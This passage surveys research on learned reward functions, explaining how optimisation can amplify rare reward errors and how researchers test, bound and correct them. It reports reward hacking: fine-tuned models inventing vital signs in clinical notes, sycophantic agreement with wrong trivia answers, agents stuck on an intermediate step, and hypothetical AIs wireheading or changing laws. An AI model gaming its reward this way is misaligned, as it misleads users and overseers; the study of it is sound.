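In the first experiment, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, had to run. The reward model always received 2,000 comparisons between clips of 50 steps, while the sampler's total training ranged up to 8 million steps. The researchers learned ten rewards for each amount of sampler training and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer sampler training produced better samplers but worse relearners. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips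 covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. The researchers suggest that from the 8-million-step clips, the reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy needs.

The second experiment showed a different mechanism. An agent in a 20 × 20 grid earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms connected by a narrow gap. The sampler spent most of its time in the inner room, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer room, and the network assigned some squares there a high reward by accident. When one of these squares had a higher learned reward than any square in the inner room, the best policy for the learned reward was to go there. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with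 returns near zero. With an ensemble of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' performance hardly changed. Averaging worked because the accidental peaks differed between networks, but it would not have removed an error that the data had led all five to make.

McKinney and colleagues did not find the effect in a simpler 10 × 10 grid, where longer sampler training increased the EPIC distance from the true reward but did not harm relearners. They caution that their tasks were small and that the remedies that worked there may not work at a larger scale. The rewards learned from demonstrations in the maze experiments by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues failed in the same way.

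Language-model developers often reuse published reward models, so they train new policies on finished ones. Training runs by Viswanathan and colleagues give some later evidence about this practice, although their policies started from a capable model rather than from random behaviour. The starting model solved 47.2% of a set of maths problems. After training on the raw scores of a published reward model, with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policies solved an average of 50.1% with Skywork V2, 48.0% with Skywork V1, 39.5% with GRM and 19.1% with ArmoRM. A stronger penalty raised the average to 48.5% with GRM but only to 20.8% with ArmoRM. All four reward models had separated good answers from bad ones at least 93% of the time.

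Successful retraining shows that the reward can guide a learner from its starting point to good behaviour, including through situations the original policy no longer visited. The result applies only to the training algorithm and environments used. For example, retraining on Reward B in the original corridor would not expose its flaw unless the designer also moved the cheese.

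## How much can be lost by optimising a reward that agrees on typical cases

A learned reward can be accurate on almost everything a policy produces today and still lead to bad results, because optimisation changes what the policy produces. The loss depends on how wrong the reward is and on how far optimisation moves the policy from outputs that anyone has checked.

### How optimisation shifts probability

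Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the usual training objective, with its penalty for moving away from a starting model, as

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 if they are identical. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Exactly one policy maximises this objective, and it gives each output

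new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

If one output has a reward 1 higher than another, optimisation multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^β. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 10. An output that the starting model almost never produces can therefore become the most common one. The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, which real training only approximates.

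### A fault in one output in a thousand

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple case with one good output and K bad ones. The intended reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one. The learned reward is also 0 for the good output, but it wrongly gives γ to each bad one. The starting model produces a bad output with total probability ε.

Let ε be 0.001 and γ be 1. The learned reward is too high by 2 on one output in a thousand and exactly right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. If a developer compared random pairs of outputs from the starting model, the learned and intended rewards would disagree about only 0.2% of the pairs. After optimisation, the share of bad outputs is

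ε e^(βγ) / (ε e^(βγ) + 1 − ε)

This is about 0.3% at β = 1, 13% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. The learned reward and its error on the starting model's outputs are the same in all three cases.

### A bound on the regret

The first theorem in the paper limits the damage for any learned reward r and intended reward h:

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

Regret here is how much lower the policy from optimising r scores than the policy from optimising h. Both policies are scored by the intended reward minus the penalty.

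Var(h − r) is the variance of the reward's error on the tested data. The bound uses the variance because a constant error does no harm.

Optimising the starting model for every mixture of r and h, from all r to all h, gives a set of policies. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between the probability that any of these policies gives to an output and the probability of that output in the tested data. The number K has a similar role in the bound for EPIC distances.

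The proof first shows that the regret equals β/2 times a weighted average of the error's variance under the policies for these mixtures. Under each of those policies, every output is at most C times as likely as it is in the tested data, so the error's variance is at most C times its variance on the tested data.

If the tested data come from the starting model, the theorem gives these results for the fault above:

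| β | Coverage factor | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 129 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 957 | 19 | 1.6 |

The variance is about 0.004 in every row, so the growth in the bound comes from β and the coverage factor. No output has an intended reward below −1, but the actual regret at β = 10 is more than 1 because the policy also incurs a penalty of 0.64 for moving so far from the starting model.

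The coverage factor has no upper limit. With data from the starting model, it can grow exponentially with β. If the tested data omit an output that the optimised policy might produce, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, however small the measured error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for an agent that learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. If the record omits states that the best policy would visit, improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

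### Choosing which outputs to label

Suppose a developer can pay experts to label some outputs and can correct the learned reward before optimising it. If the labelled outputs come from the starting model, and a fraction ε = 0.001 of that model's outputs are bad, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 labels include no bad output.

Finding one bad output may not be enough either, because in the simple case a label corrects the reward only for the output the expert saw. If there are 100 equally likely bad outputs and the experts find 88 of them, the other 12 still make up 73% of what the policy produces at β = 10. Even a single missed output would make up 18%.

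Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which picks outputs that optimisation could make common. The developer considers every reward function within a certain distance of the current one and works out the highest probability each output could have after optimisation for any of them. The developer then draws outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities. No other way of drawing outputs has a smaller worst-case coverage factor over these reward functions.

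The calculation is easy because the reward most favourable to a given output is one that raises the score of that output alone. If p is the output's probability under the policy optimised for the current reward, its highest probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−βσ))

where σ is the most that the ball allows its score to rise. The developer can therefore generate outputs from the optimised policy and keep each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. If βσ is large, this procedure rejects nearly everything. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for rare outputs, which worked in small artificial settings but which nobody has yet demonstrated at scale for language models.

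In the simple case, the number of labels needed grows like (K/ε) log K when outputs are drawn from the starting model and like K log K when they are drawn from the envelope. No method of drawing outputs can improve on K log K growth. For 100 bad outputs and ε = 0.001, the theorem implies that 71,000 labels on the starting model's outputs would, with 95% probability, still miss at least 12 bad outputs. About 1,500 labels on outputs from the envelope would find all 100 with 95% probability, as long as β is at least 6.9 and the ball is wide enough.

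The bound on regret holds for any two reward functions, but the case for the envelope rests on the assumption that the intended reward and the corrected reward both lie in the ball. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this assumption. The ball limits how much the intended and current rewards differ on outputs of the optimised policy, so checking it would require the labels the developer is trying to use sparingly. If the intended reward lies outside the ball, the true coverage factor may be larger than the developer calculated.

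### Clinical notes and flattering answers

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments. A second language model provided the reward by scoring how complete each note was. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the intended reward. The completeness score wrongly gave credit for vital signs even if the note invented them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other vital signs, and received full marks.

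Another model rewrote the scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, which came either from the starting model or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the note-writer on the corrected score, with these results after 128 updates:

| | Untrained | Labels on typical notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
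| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Original completeness score | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original score rose in both cases, and it rose more for the worse notes. Both sets of labels led to instructions against inventing facts, but only the instructions based on envelope notes set the lowest possible mark for made-up vital signs. Envelope labels prevented damage more than they improved the notes, since the gain over the untrained model was well within the margin of error. The results also varied considerably between the three training runs, and no physician reviewed the notes.

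The second experiment isolates the effect of the labels. A language model answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and could choose only the right answer or the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. Having only two possible answers made it possible to calculate the result of optimisation exactly, without training a model. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising for the uncorrected judge's reward raised this to 6% at β = 1, 38% at β = 4 and 90% at β = 8.

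At β = 4, the error rate was 33.5% after 256 labels on typical answers, but 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. About half the answers drawn from the envelope are wrong, because for each answer the ball contains a reward that would make it nearly certain. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the starting model.

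A simpler strategy is to optimise the flawed reward first and then label the resulting policy's outputs. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of training already do something similar. For clinical notes, this strategy worked about as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels on typical notes. The strategy works less well when some of the reward's errors are larger than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the learned reward gave them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimised policy almost always produced the first, so the labels corrected the reward for that output and left the other three errors in place for the next round of optimisation. The strategy can also fail if the reward is too low for good, ordinary outputs, because the optimised policy stops producing them, so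 nobody labels them.

### A limit for every learner

A better learning algorithm cannot always make up for poor coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, consider a learner that receives N ratings of answers that someone else chose. They prove that for every such learner, some intended reward leads to an expected regret of at least

(1/48) × (√(C × E) + R × √(C × log₂ F / N))

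Here regret has its usual meaning, with no penalty term. F is the number of reward functions the learner considers, E is the mean squared error of the best of them on the data, and R is the maximum reward. C again measures coverage. The theorem also applies to learners that choose a policy without estimating a reward.

In this construction, every prompt has two possible answers, and the data include the second answer only once in C times. The second answer is slightly better than the first for some prompts and slightly worse for others, with no pattern. There are so many prompts that the second answer appears too rarely for each one to show which answer is better, so the learner can only guess.

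The data seldom include the second answer, so errors on it have little effect on the average error. With C = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the best available function in the construction is off by 0.14 on the second answer to every prompt where it is wrong. This is why C multiplies E in the first term.

More ratings reduce the second term but not the first. This result relies on a construction that uses more prompts as N grows. With a fixed set of prompts, enough ratings would eventually show which answer is better for each one, so the regret would not persist forever.

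The theorem concerns data collected in advance. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a learner can gain by collecting new comparisons as it improves. Each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next outputs cover the best policy's outputs better and comparing them is more informative. To reach an error of e, the learner needs on the order of C × log(1/e) comparisons, whereas comparisons from the starting model alone can require C/e². For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5C instead of 10,000C. The first batch must still be larger than a threshold that depends on coverage, and the result assumes that people's comparisons of the new outputs follow the Bradley-Terry model.

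### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The faults so far were arbitrary, but people can also introduce a systematic one, because they often prefer something for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that even a slightly wrong reward learned from such preferences can produce the worst possible policy.

The environment has three states. In the waiting state, which has a reward of 0, an agent that tries to leave has a small probability p of reaching the means state at each step. The means state has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can either stay or move to the goal state, which has a large reward M. After the goal state, it returns to the waiting state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

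Let p be 0.01 and M be 100. Suppose that the learned reward is correct except in the means state, where it gives 5 (M/20) instead of −1:

| Policy | Average intended reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means state and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The best policy for the learned reward stays in the means state forever, which is the worst policy for the intended reward. Visiting the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 100 steps for the next chance. Any reward above 0.99 in the means state, about 1% of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

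Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the learned and intended rewards have a correlation of 0.998 on the states visited by the policy that always moves on. That policy spends about 1% of its time in the means state, while the best policy for the learned reward spends all its time there.

Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − b) × intended reward + b × value of the state

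The value of a state is the expected future reward from there under a good policy, compared with that policy's long-run average. The means state's value is about 97 higher than the waiting state's because the goal is one step away. With the numbers above, the worst policy becomes optimal once b exceeds about 2%. For any fixed b above 0, however small, the worst policy provably becomes optimal if M is large enough and p is small enough.

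The standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this mixture of reward and value because it assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. If people also consider where the clip ends up, the learned reward includes some of the value of the final state. In the extreme case where people compare single steps from the same state, unlimited data produce a learned reward equal to the value plus a constant. Potential shaping also assigns a number to each state, but it subtracts that number when the agent leaves, whereas this learned reward adds the state's value again at every step the agent stays.

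Marklund and colleagues cite an example from the 2018 Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward function learned from experts' sessions might assign high reward to the short exercises themselves. The AI could then get more reward by repeating those exercises forever than by curing the patient, who would no longer need it.

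In both examples, the agent can't reach the goal often, but it can return to a step on the way any number of times. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition of a mixture.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The bounds allow for the worst reward error compatible with the data, but actual errors are often less harmful. Even in the simple case with one bad output in a thousand, the bound at β = 10 was 12 times the actual regret. A smaller β or early stopping keeps the coverage factor low.

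Another reason is that one label can correct many outputs. The label counts for envelope sampling are based on the assumption that learning about one bad output reveals nothing about the others. In the clinical experiment, eight notes were enough because the new instructions applied to all invented vital signs, not just the ones in those notes. Similarly, Kim and colleagues point out that if a reward depends on a limited number of features, the data only need to vary those features enough. The resulting coverage factor may be far smaller than the largest ratio between the probabilities of individual outputs. This helps only if the features can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

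A limit on the largest error is also more useful than a limit on the average error. Lee and colleagues note that their lower bound is consistent with earlier methods that avoid the extra regret from poor coverage when the reward is nearly right on every output. In their construction, the part of the regret due to misspecification is about as large as the largest error. It is much larger than the average error only because the large errors are on rare outputs.

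Actual training may also never find a rare fault. Policy gradient methods sample outputs from the current policy and make the high-scoring ones more likely, so they learn little about outputs they rarely sample. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors on outputs with a low initial probability, or on outputs to which the learned reward gives a low score, have a negligible effect on this kind of training. The formula for perfect optimisation overstates the danger in such cases. But a fault has to be very rare for training to miss it. In the clinical experiment, which used a different training method, notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from only 1.6% of the untrained model's output to about 20% after training.

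Errors in a learned reward can also help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a policy can start to favour mediocre outputs early in training and keep producing them for an arbitrarily long time. If the learned reward wrongly scores these outputs as bad, the policy can avoid getting stuck on them, and its intended reward can improve faster than it would with correct scores.

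## Whether local agreement justifies treating a learned reward as the intended one

A learned reward that passes every available test may still not be the intended one. Passing does exclude many alternatives. For example, a few comparisons in the training corridor rule out a reward for reaching cell 1. But episodes with the cheese in cell 5 cannot distinguish Reward A (cheese) from Reward B (cell 5), so a developer who considers them equally likely at first should still do so after a million such episodes.

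The conclusion therefore also assumes that the learner has found the intended reward among all those that fit the tested cases. Wider testing makes this assumption easier to satisfy because fewer rewards fit all the cases. Beyond the tested cases, the assumption needs other support, such as a reason to think the intended reward is the simplest one that fits, or the one a neural network tends to learn.

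### Features that come apart

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the CoinRun study, gives a general reason to doubt the assumption. He argues that most words for what people value stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together. Happy people, for example, tend to feel content, smile, and say that they are happy. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Armstrong calls this separation of features model splintering, and a reward defined in terms of the bundle splinters too.

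In the main example, an AI talks to people, who then click a button to say whether the conversation left them happy or disappointed. The developers give a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Suppose the AI later learns to detect whether someone was in a good mood at the start. It can now predict clicks better, but the meaning of the reward is as clear as before.

Next, the AI learns to detect smiles. It rechecks the training data and finds that people smiled in almost exactly the conversations that earned a reward of 1, so the reward might depend on clicks, smiles or some mixture. This ambiguity is harmless while clicks and smiles go together, because anything that increases one also increases the other. The reward splinters only when the AI encounters many cases where they differ, such as when a smiling person leaves without clicking or a bored one clicks at random.

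The developers used clicks to assign the training labels, so clicks fit the labels perfectly. Smiles fit slightly less well, but Armstrong considers them a much more reliable sign of happiness. A candidate reward can therefore fit the data better than another and still be a worse guide to what the developers wanted.

Two goals can also conflict for the first time after training. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. Its training cases involve either enforcing the law or making someone happy, but never both, so the data don't determine what to do when the two conflict. More learning can sometimes resolve the conflict. If the AI finds that its programmers approve of both law enforcement and happiness, it might infer that the underlying goal was approval, which also applies to cases involving both.

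In these examples, the AI discovers differences that already existed, but it can also create them. During training, the law is fixed, so "enforce the law" has a clear meaning. A powerful AI might be able to satisfy the reward by changing the law to make enforcement easy. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a similar case with pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". An AI that gains the ability to edit the text can put "happy" on a sad face. No test on the original pictures could show whether the reward was for the face or for the word, and the problem arises only because the AI has become more capable.

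Armstrong (2021), in *Immobile AI makes a move*, proposes an experiment on this problem. An agent that cannot move or turn its head is rewarded for using a laser to push black cubes to the bottom right of its view. It can then walk around, but gets no more information about the reward. It could return to its old position and push cubes as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube appears to move down and to the right. Both satisfy the training reward. Turning its head is a form of wireheading, in which an agent gets the signal of success without achieving the goal.

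### Measuring the conflict between candidates

Armstrong suggests a way to detect when a reward has splintered. Let R be the reward labels in the training data. Each candidate reward r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

where d(r, R) measures how far r is from the labels and c(r) measures how complicated r is. Candidates that fit well and are simple get the most weight. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that any policy can achieve in the world as the AI now understands it. The measure of divergence is

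Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The left-hand term is what the AI could achieve if it could pursue each candidate separately. The right-hand term is what it can achieve with a single policy for the weighted mixture. The difference is 0 if one policy is best for all the candidates and grows as the candidates conflict more.

In the corridor, suppose that A and B are the only candidates and are equally simple. If we scale their weights to ½ each, the measure gives:

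| Position of the cheese | Best value under A | Best value under B | Best value of the mixture | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the cheese in cell 2, an agent that pursues only B gets nothing under A. The divergence is still small, because an agent can fetch the cheese first and then walk to cell 5. With the cheese in cell 1, fetching it ends the episode, so the agent has to choose between the cheese and cell 5. The measure therefore distinguishes situations where the agent can satisfy both rewards from those where it must choose one.

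This approach is limited in practice because the AI must work out the best policy for every candidate reward, which is much harder in a realistic environment than in a corridor. The candidates must also include the intended reward or something close to it. If they are all versions of B, the divergence is 0 everywhere.

The mixture would be a poor objective. Suppose a candidate with a weight of 1% assigns a reward of 1,000 to some event that never occurred in training. That event is worth 10 in the mixture, so the best policy for the mixture might pursue it at the expense of everything the more likely candidates reward. Armstrong uses the measure as a warning that the AI should become more cautious or ask people for help.

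### Whether simplicity selects the intended reward

A defender of local agreement can reply that most rewards that fit the data are contrived. For example, a reward for getting cheese until next Tuesday and avoiding it afterwards fits every training episode so far, but it is not a serious candidate. If learners prefer simple rewards, and the intended reward is simple, local agreement might be enough.

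Armstrong accepts part of this argument. He told AXRP that if developers train an AI on videos of happy people, the hypothesis "produce videos like these" will always fit best, because it fits perfectly. But he also strongly believes that an AI with a good model of the world would easily find the hypothesis that the videos are about real people being happy, which is much simpler than one that connects them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers can rule out the first, wireheaded hypothesis, the next one might be close to what they want. He acknowledged that he had not proved this.

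On this account, preferring simpler rewards narrows the list of candidates but ranks the wrong one first. The corridor has the same problem, since "go to the right-hand end" is at least as simple as "find the cheese". When a reward is learned from demonstrations, simplicity may not even settle whether a person likes or dislikes an outcome. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, describes an ambiguity between planning well for a goal and planning perversely for its opposite. Preferring short explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity, because reversing both the goal and the planning makes the explanation barely longer.

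What counts as simple also depends on which features the learner uses. In one of Armstrong's examples, each picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures equally well from the upper left curve of one zero, or from any of hundreds of other fragments. If the program also sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can work out that the two digits vary separately and that the fragments of each digit stay together. A learner can therefore use unlabelled data to find which candidates are worth distinguishing, but not to determine which one the developers intended.

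### Coherent preferences that training did not determine

Whether a learner's biases select the intended reward is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents saw the maze as an image. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per object. Some mazes contained a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained without distractors.

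The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between, say, a blue cross and a red ring.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A single reward function could therefore describe an agent's behaviour outside training fairly well.

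That reward function depended on which features were easiest for the network to learn. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But two agents generalised differently even though their training tasks had the same structure and left the same ambiguity between colour and shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

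Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts these preferences. It includes a table of how much training on one feature increases or decreases the value of another. If all values start at zero, their fitted table gives these values for two new objects, as percentages of the value of the object in training:

| Object in training | Same shape in blue | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% |
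| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained less. An agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that trained only on the red cross, although both finished with the same task and reward. A version of the model that used only the last task predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with 88% for the full model. A version that used both tasks but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

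Coherent behaviour is therefore no evidence that the reward is the intended one. The training reward would be the same whether the designer wanted crosses or red things, so an agent that coherently pursues crosses could be pursuing the wrong goal. The learner's bias may also differ in another environment. In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained on a yellow line usually chose the yellow gem over the red line, so colour mattered more than shape.

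More modestly, the experiments suggest that if developers can predict how a network generalises, they can choose training tasks that lead to the intended preferences, instead of assuming that any task will. The evidence is still narrow, because Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

### Local accuracy when each mistake is cheap

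A developer may not need the learned reward to be right everywhere. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can collect new data and retrain the system many times within that period. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

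In such a situation, developers can train on whatever decisions arise. If circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and the total harm stays small. If someone moves the cheese to cell 1 in the corridor, the agent walks to the wrong end. The designer then scores those episodes 0 and retrains the agent. This loses a few pieces of cheese, but the designer never has to predict where the cheese will be next.

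Christiano states the goal formally. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, should be at most on the order of

ρ × k × √T

Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 10. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total value at stake, and the bound would be useless.

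The argument for this bound relies on measuring the loss from each decision as if the system will behave well afterwards, so that the losses add up to the total shortfall without double counting. Standard results on online learning limit this sum if the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no bad local solutions. Training a neural network is not convex, and Christiano has no proof for that case, but he expects something similar to hold as long as a well-behaved model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one.

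This argument justifies relying on local accuracy only if the training signal stays accurate as the cases change. A learned reward's past accuracy does not guarantee this. Retraining the policy on a frozen Reward B, for example, would only reinforce the mistake. Someone has to judge the new cases correctly, which in practice means updating the reward as well as the policy.

People may also be unable to judge the new cases. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still do great harm if people did not understand the steps, because each one would look acceptable and receive a good score. One reader later commented that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, partly because AI catastrophe scenarios now depend more on abrupt and irreversible changes. Even then, the problem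 of gradual harms would remain unsolved wherever developers cannot recognise them.

### A stated reward as evidence about one environment

Another option is to keep the learned reward but limit what a system infers from it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, so a reward provides little evidence about what they want in other environments.

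They describe each reward by a list of weights w on features of the environment, such as the number of steps on grass. The system first works out what behaviour the stated reward would produce in the training environment and counts the features of that behaviour. Call the average counts φ. The probability that the intended weights are w is then

P(w | stated reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

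P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the stated reward. The product w·φ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were the intended weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have stated, so the stated reward counts as evidence for w only if it leads to better behaviour, judged by w, than the alternatives would have.

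The formula depends on the stated reward only through the behaviour it produces in training. In the corridor with the cheese in cell 5, A and B produce the same behaviour, and that behaviour is equally good under both. A designer who states B therefore doesn't change the relative odds the system assigns to A and B.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate inverse reward design with a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass, and forgets about lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight through lava. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count there is 0 whatever reward Alice might have stated. In inverse reward design, the weight on lava therefore drops out of the exponential and of Z(w), so the robot treats Alice's reward as containing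 no information about lava and leaves its beliefs about lava unchanged.

The robot still has to decide what to do with this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 8 steps. The robot considers three equally likely values for crossing the lava:

| Value of crossing the lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
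| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct route, as if it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on randomly generated maps. The training maps had no lava, but about 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The training data therefore couldn't show which sensor the reward should depend on. The robot using worst-case planning went to a target that both sensors recognised.

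In a harder version, the cautious robot had no feature for lava and saw each square only as 50 numbers. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to these numbers. Both this robot and one that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the raw numbers, and also work out how uncertain that explanation was.

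*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the method to combine evidence from several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method treats each one as independent evidence about a single true reward. In the corridor, the designer could write "reach cell 5" for one position of the cheese and "reach cell 1" for another. Neither reward works in both environments, but a reward for reaching the cheese explains why the designer wrote each of them.

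Inverse reward design assumes that the intended reward, or a good approximation of it, is among the candidates, which in these experiments were all weighted sums of features. It also assumes that designers make unsystematic mistakes, but people who reward a means as if it were an end make the same mistake repeatedly. Computing Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have stated, so the researchers had to approximate it. Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's proposal for the immobile agent, recalled that at least one attempt to scale up inverse reward design had been difficult. Adam Gleave replied that the useful property is an explicit probability distribution over rewards, which other methods, including comparison-based ones, could also provide.

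### Checking the policy instead of the reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues take their theorem on hackable pairs to mean that a learned reward is almost certainly hackable. They therefore suggest viewing it as an aid to training a policy, not as a specification of what the policy should do. Developers would use the reward in a safe, controlled setting, then validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

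They also doubt that rewarding only a narrow task removes the need to specify broader values. By the theorem, if people care about anything besides clean dishes, some policy change will increase the reward for washing dishes and make things worse overall. But they caution against strong conclusions because their strict definition of hacking also counts unlikely cases, such as a policy that washes dishes badly but happens to solve climate change.

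A policy is easier to check than a reward in one important respect. A reward has to be right about everything that any policy trained on it might do, while developers only need to check what a finished policy does, which they can see by running it. In support of this distinction, McKinney and colleagues found that rewards that had helped to train good policies often failed to train new ones.

But validation has the same coverage problem. A policy that always walks right passes every test with the cheese in cell 5. If a policy does something harmful in one episode in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test episodes without doing so. Validation also covers only the policy the developers tested, so they have to validate again after further training.

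### Mixing candidates or asking for more labels

A system that knows its reward is ambiguous can look for behaviour that is acceptable under every candidate reward, or it can ask people which one they meant. Planning for the worst case is an extreme form of the first approach. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong mentions a milder version that adds up the logarithms of the candidates' values. Suppose one candidate rewards human flourishing, another rewards paperclips, and the system has 100 units of resources to divide between them. The sum is highest when each gets 50 units, and it is infinitely low if either gets nothing. Providing even a small amount of something that might be important therefore raises the sum a lot.

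Dividing resources among the candidate reward functions works when they reward different but compatible outcomes, but not when they reward opposite ones. In Armstrong's example, one candidate rewards extreme suffering, and no allocation can reconcile it with a candidate that rewards happiness.

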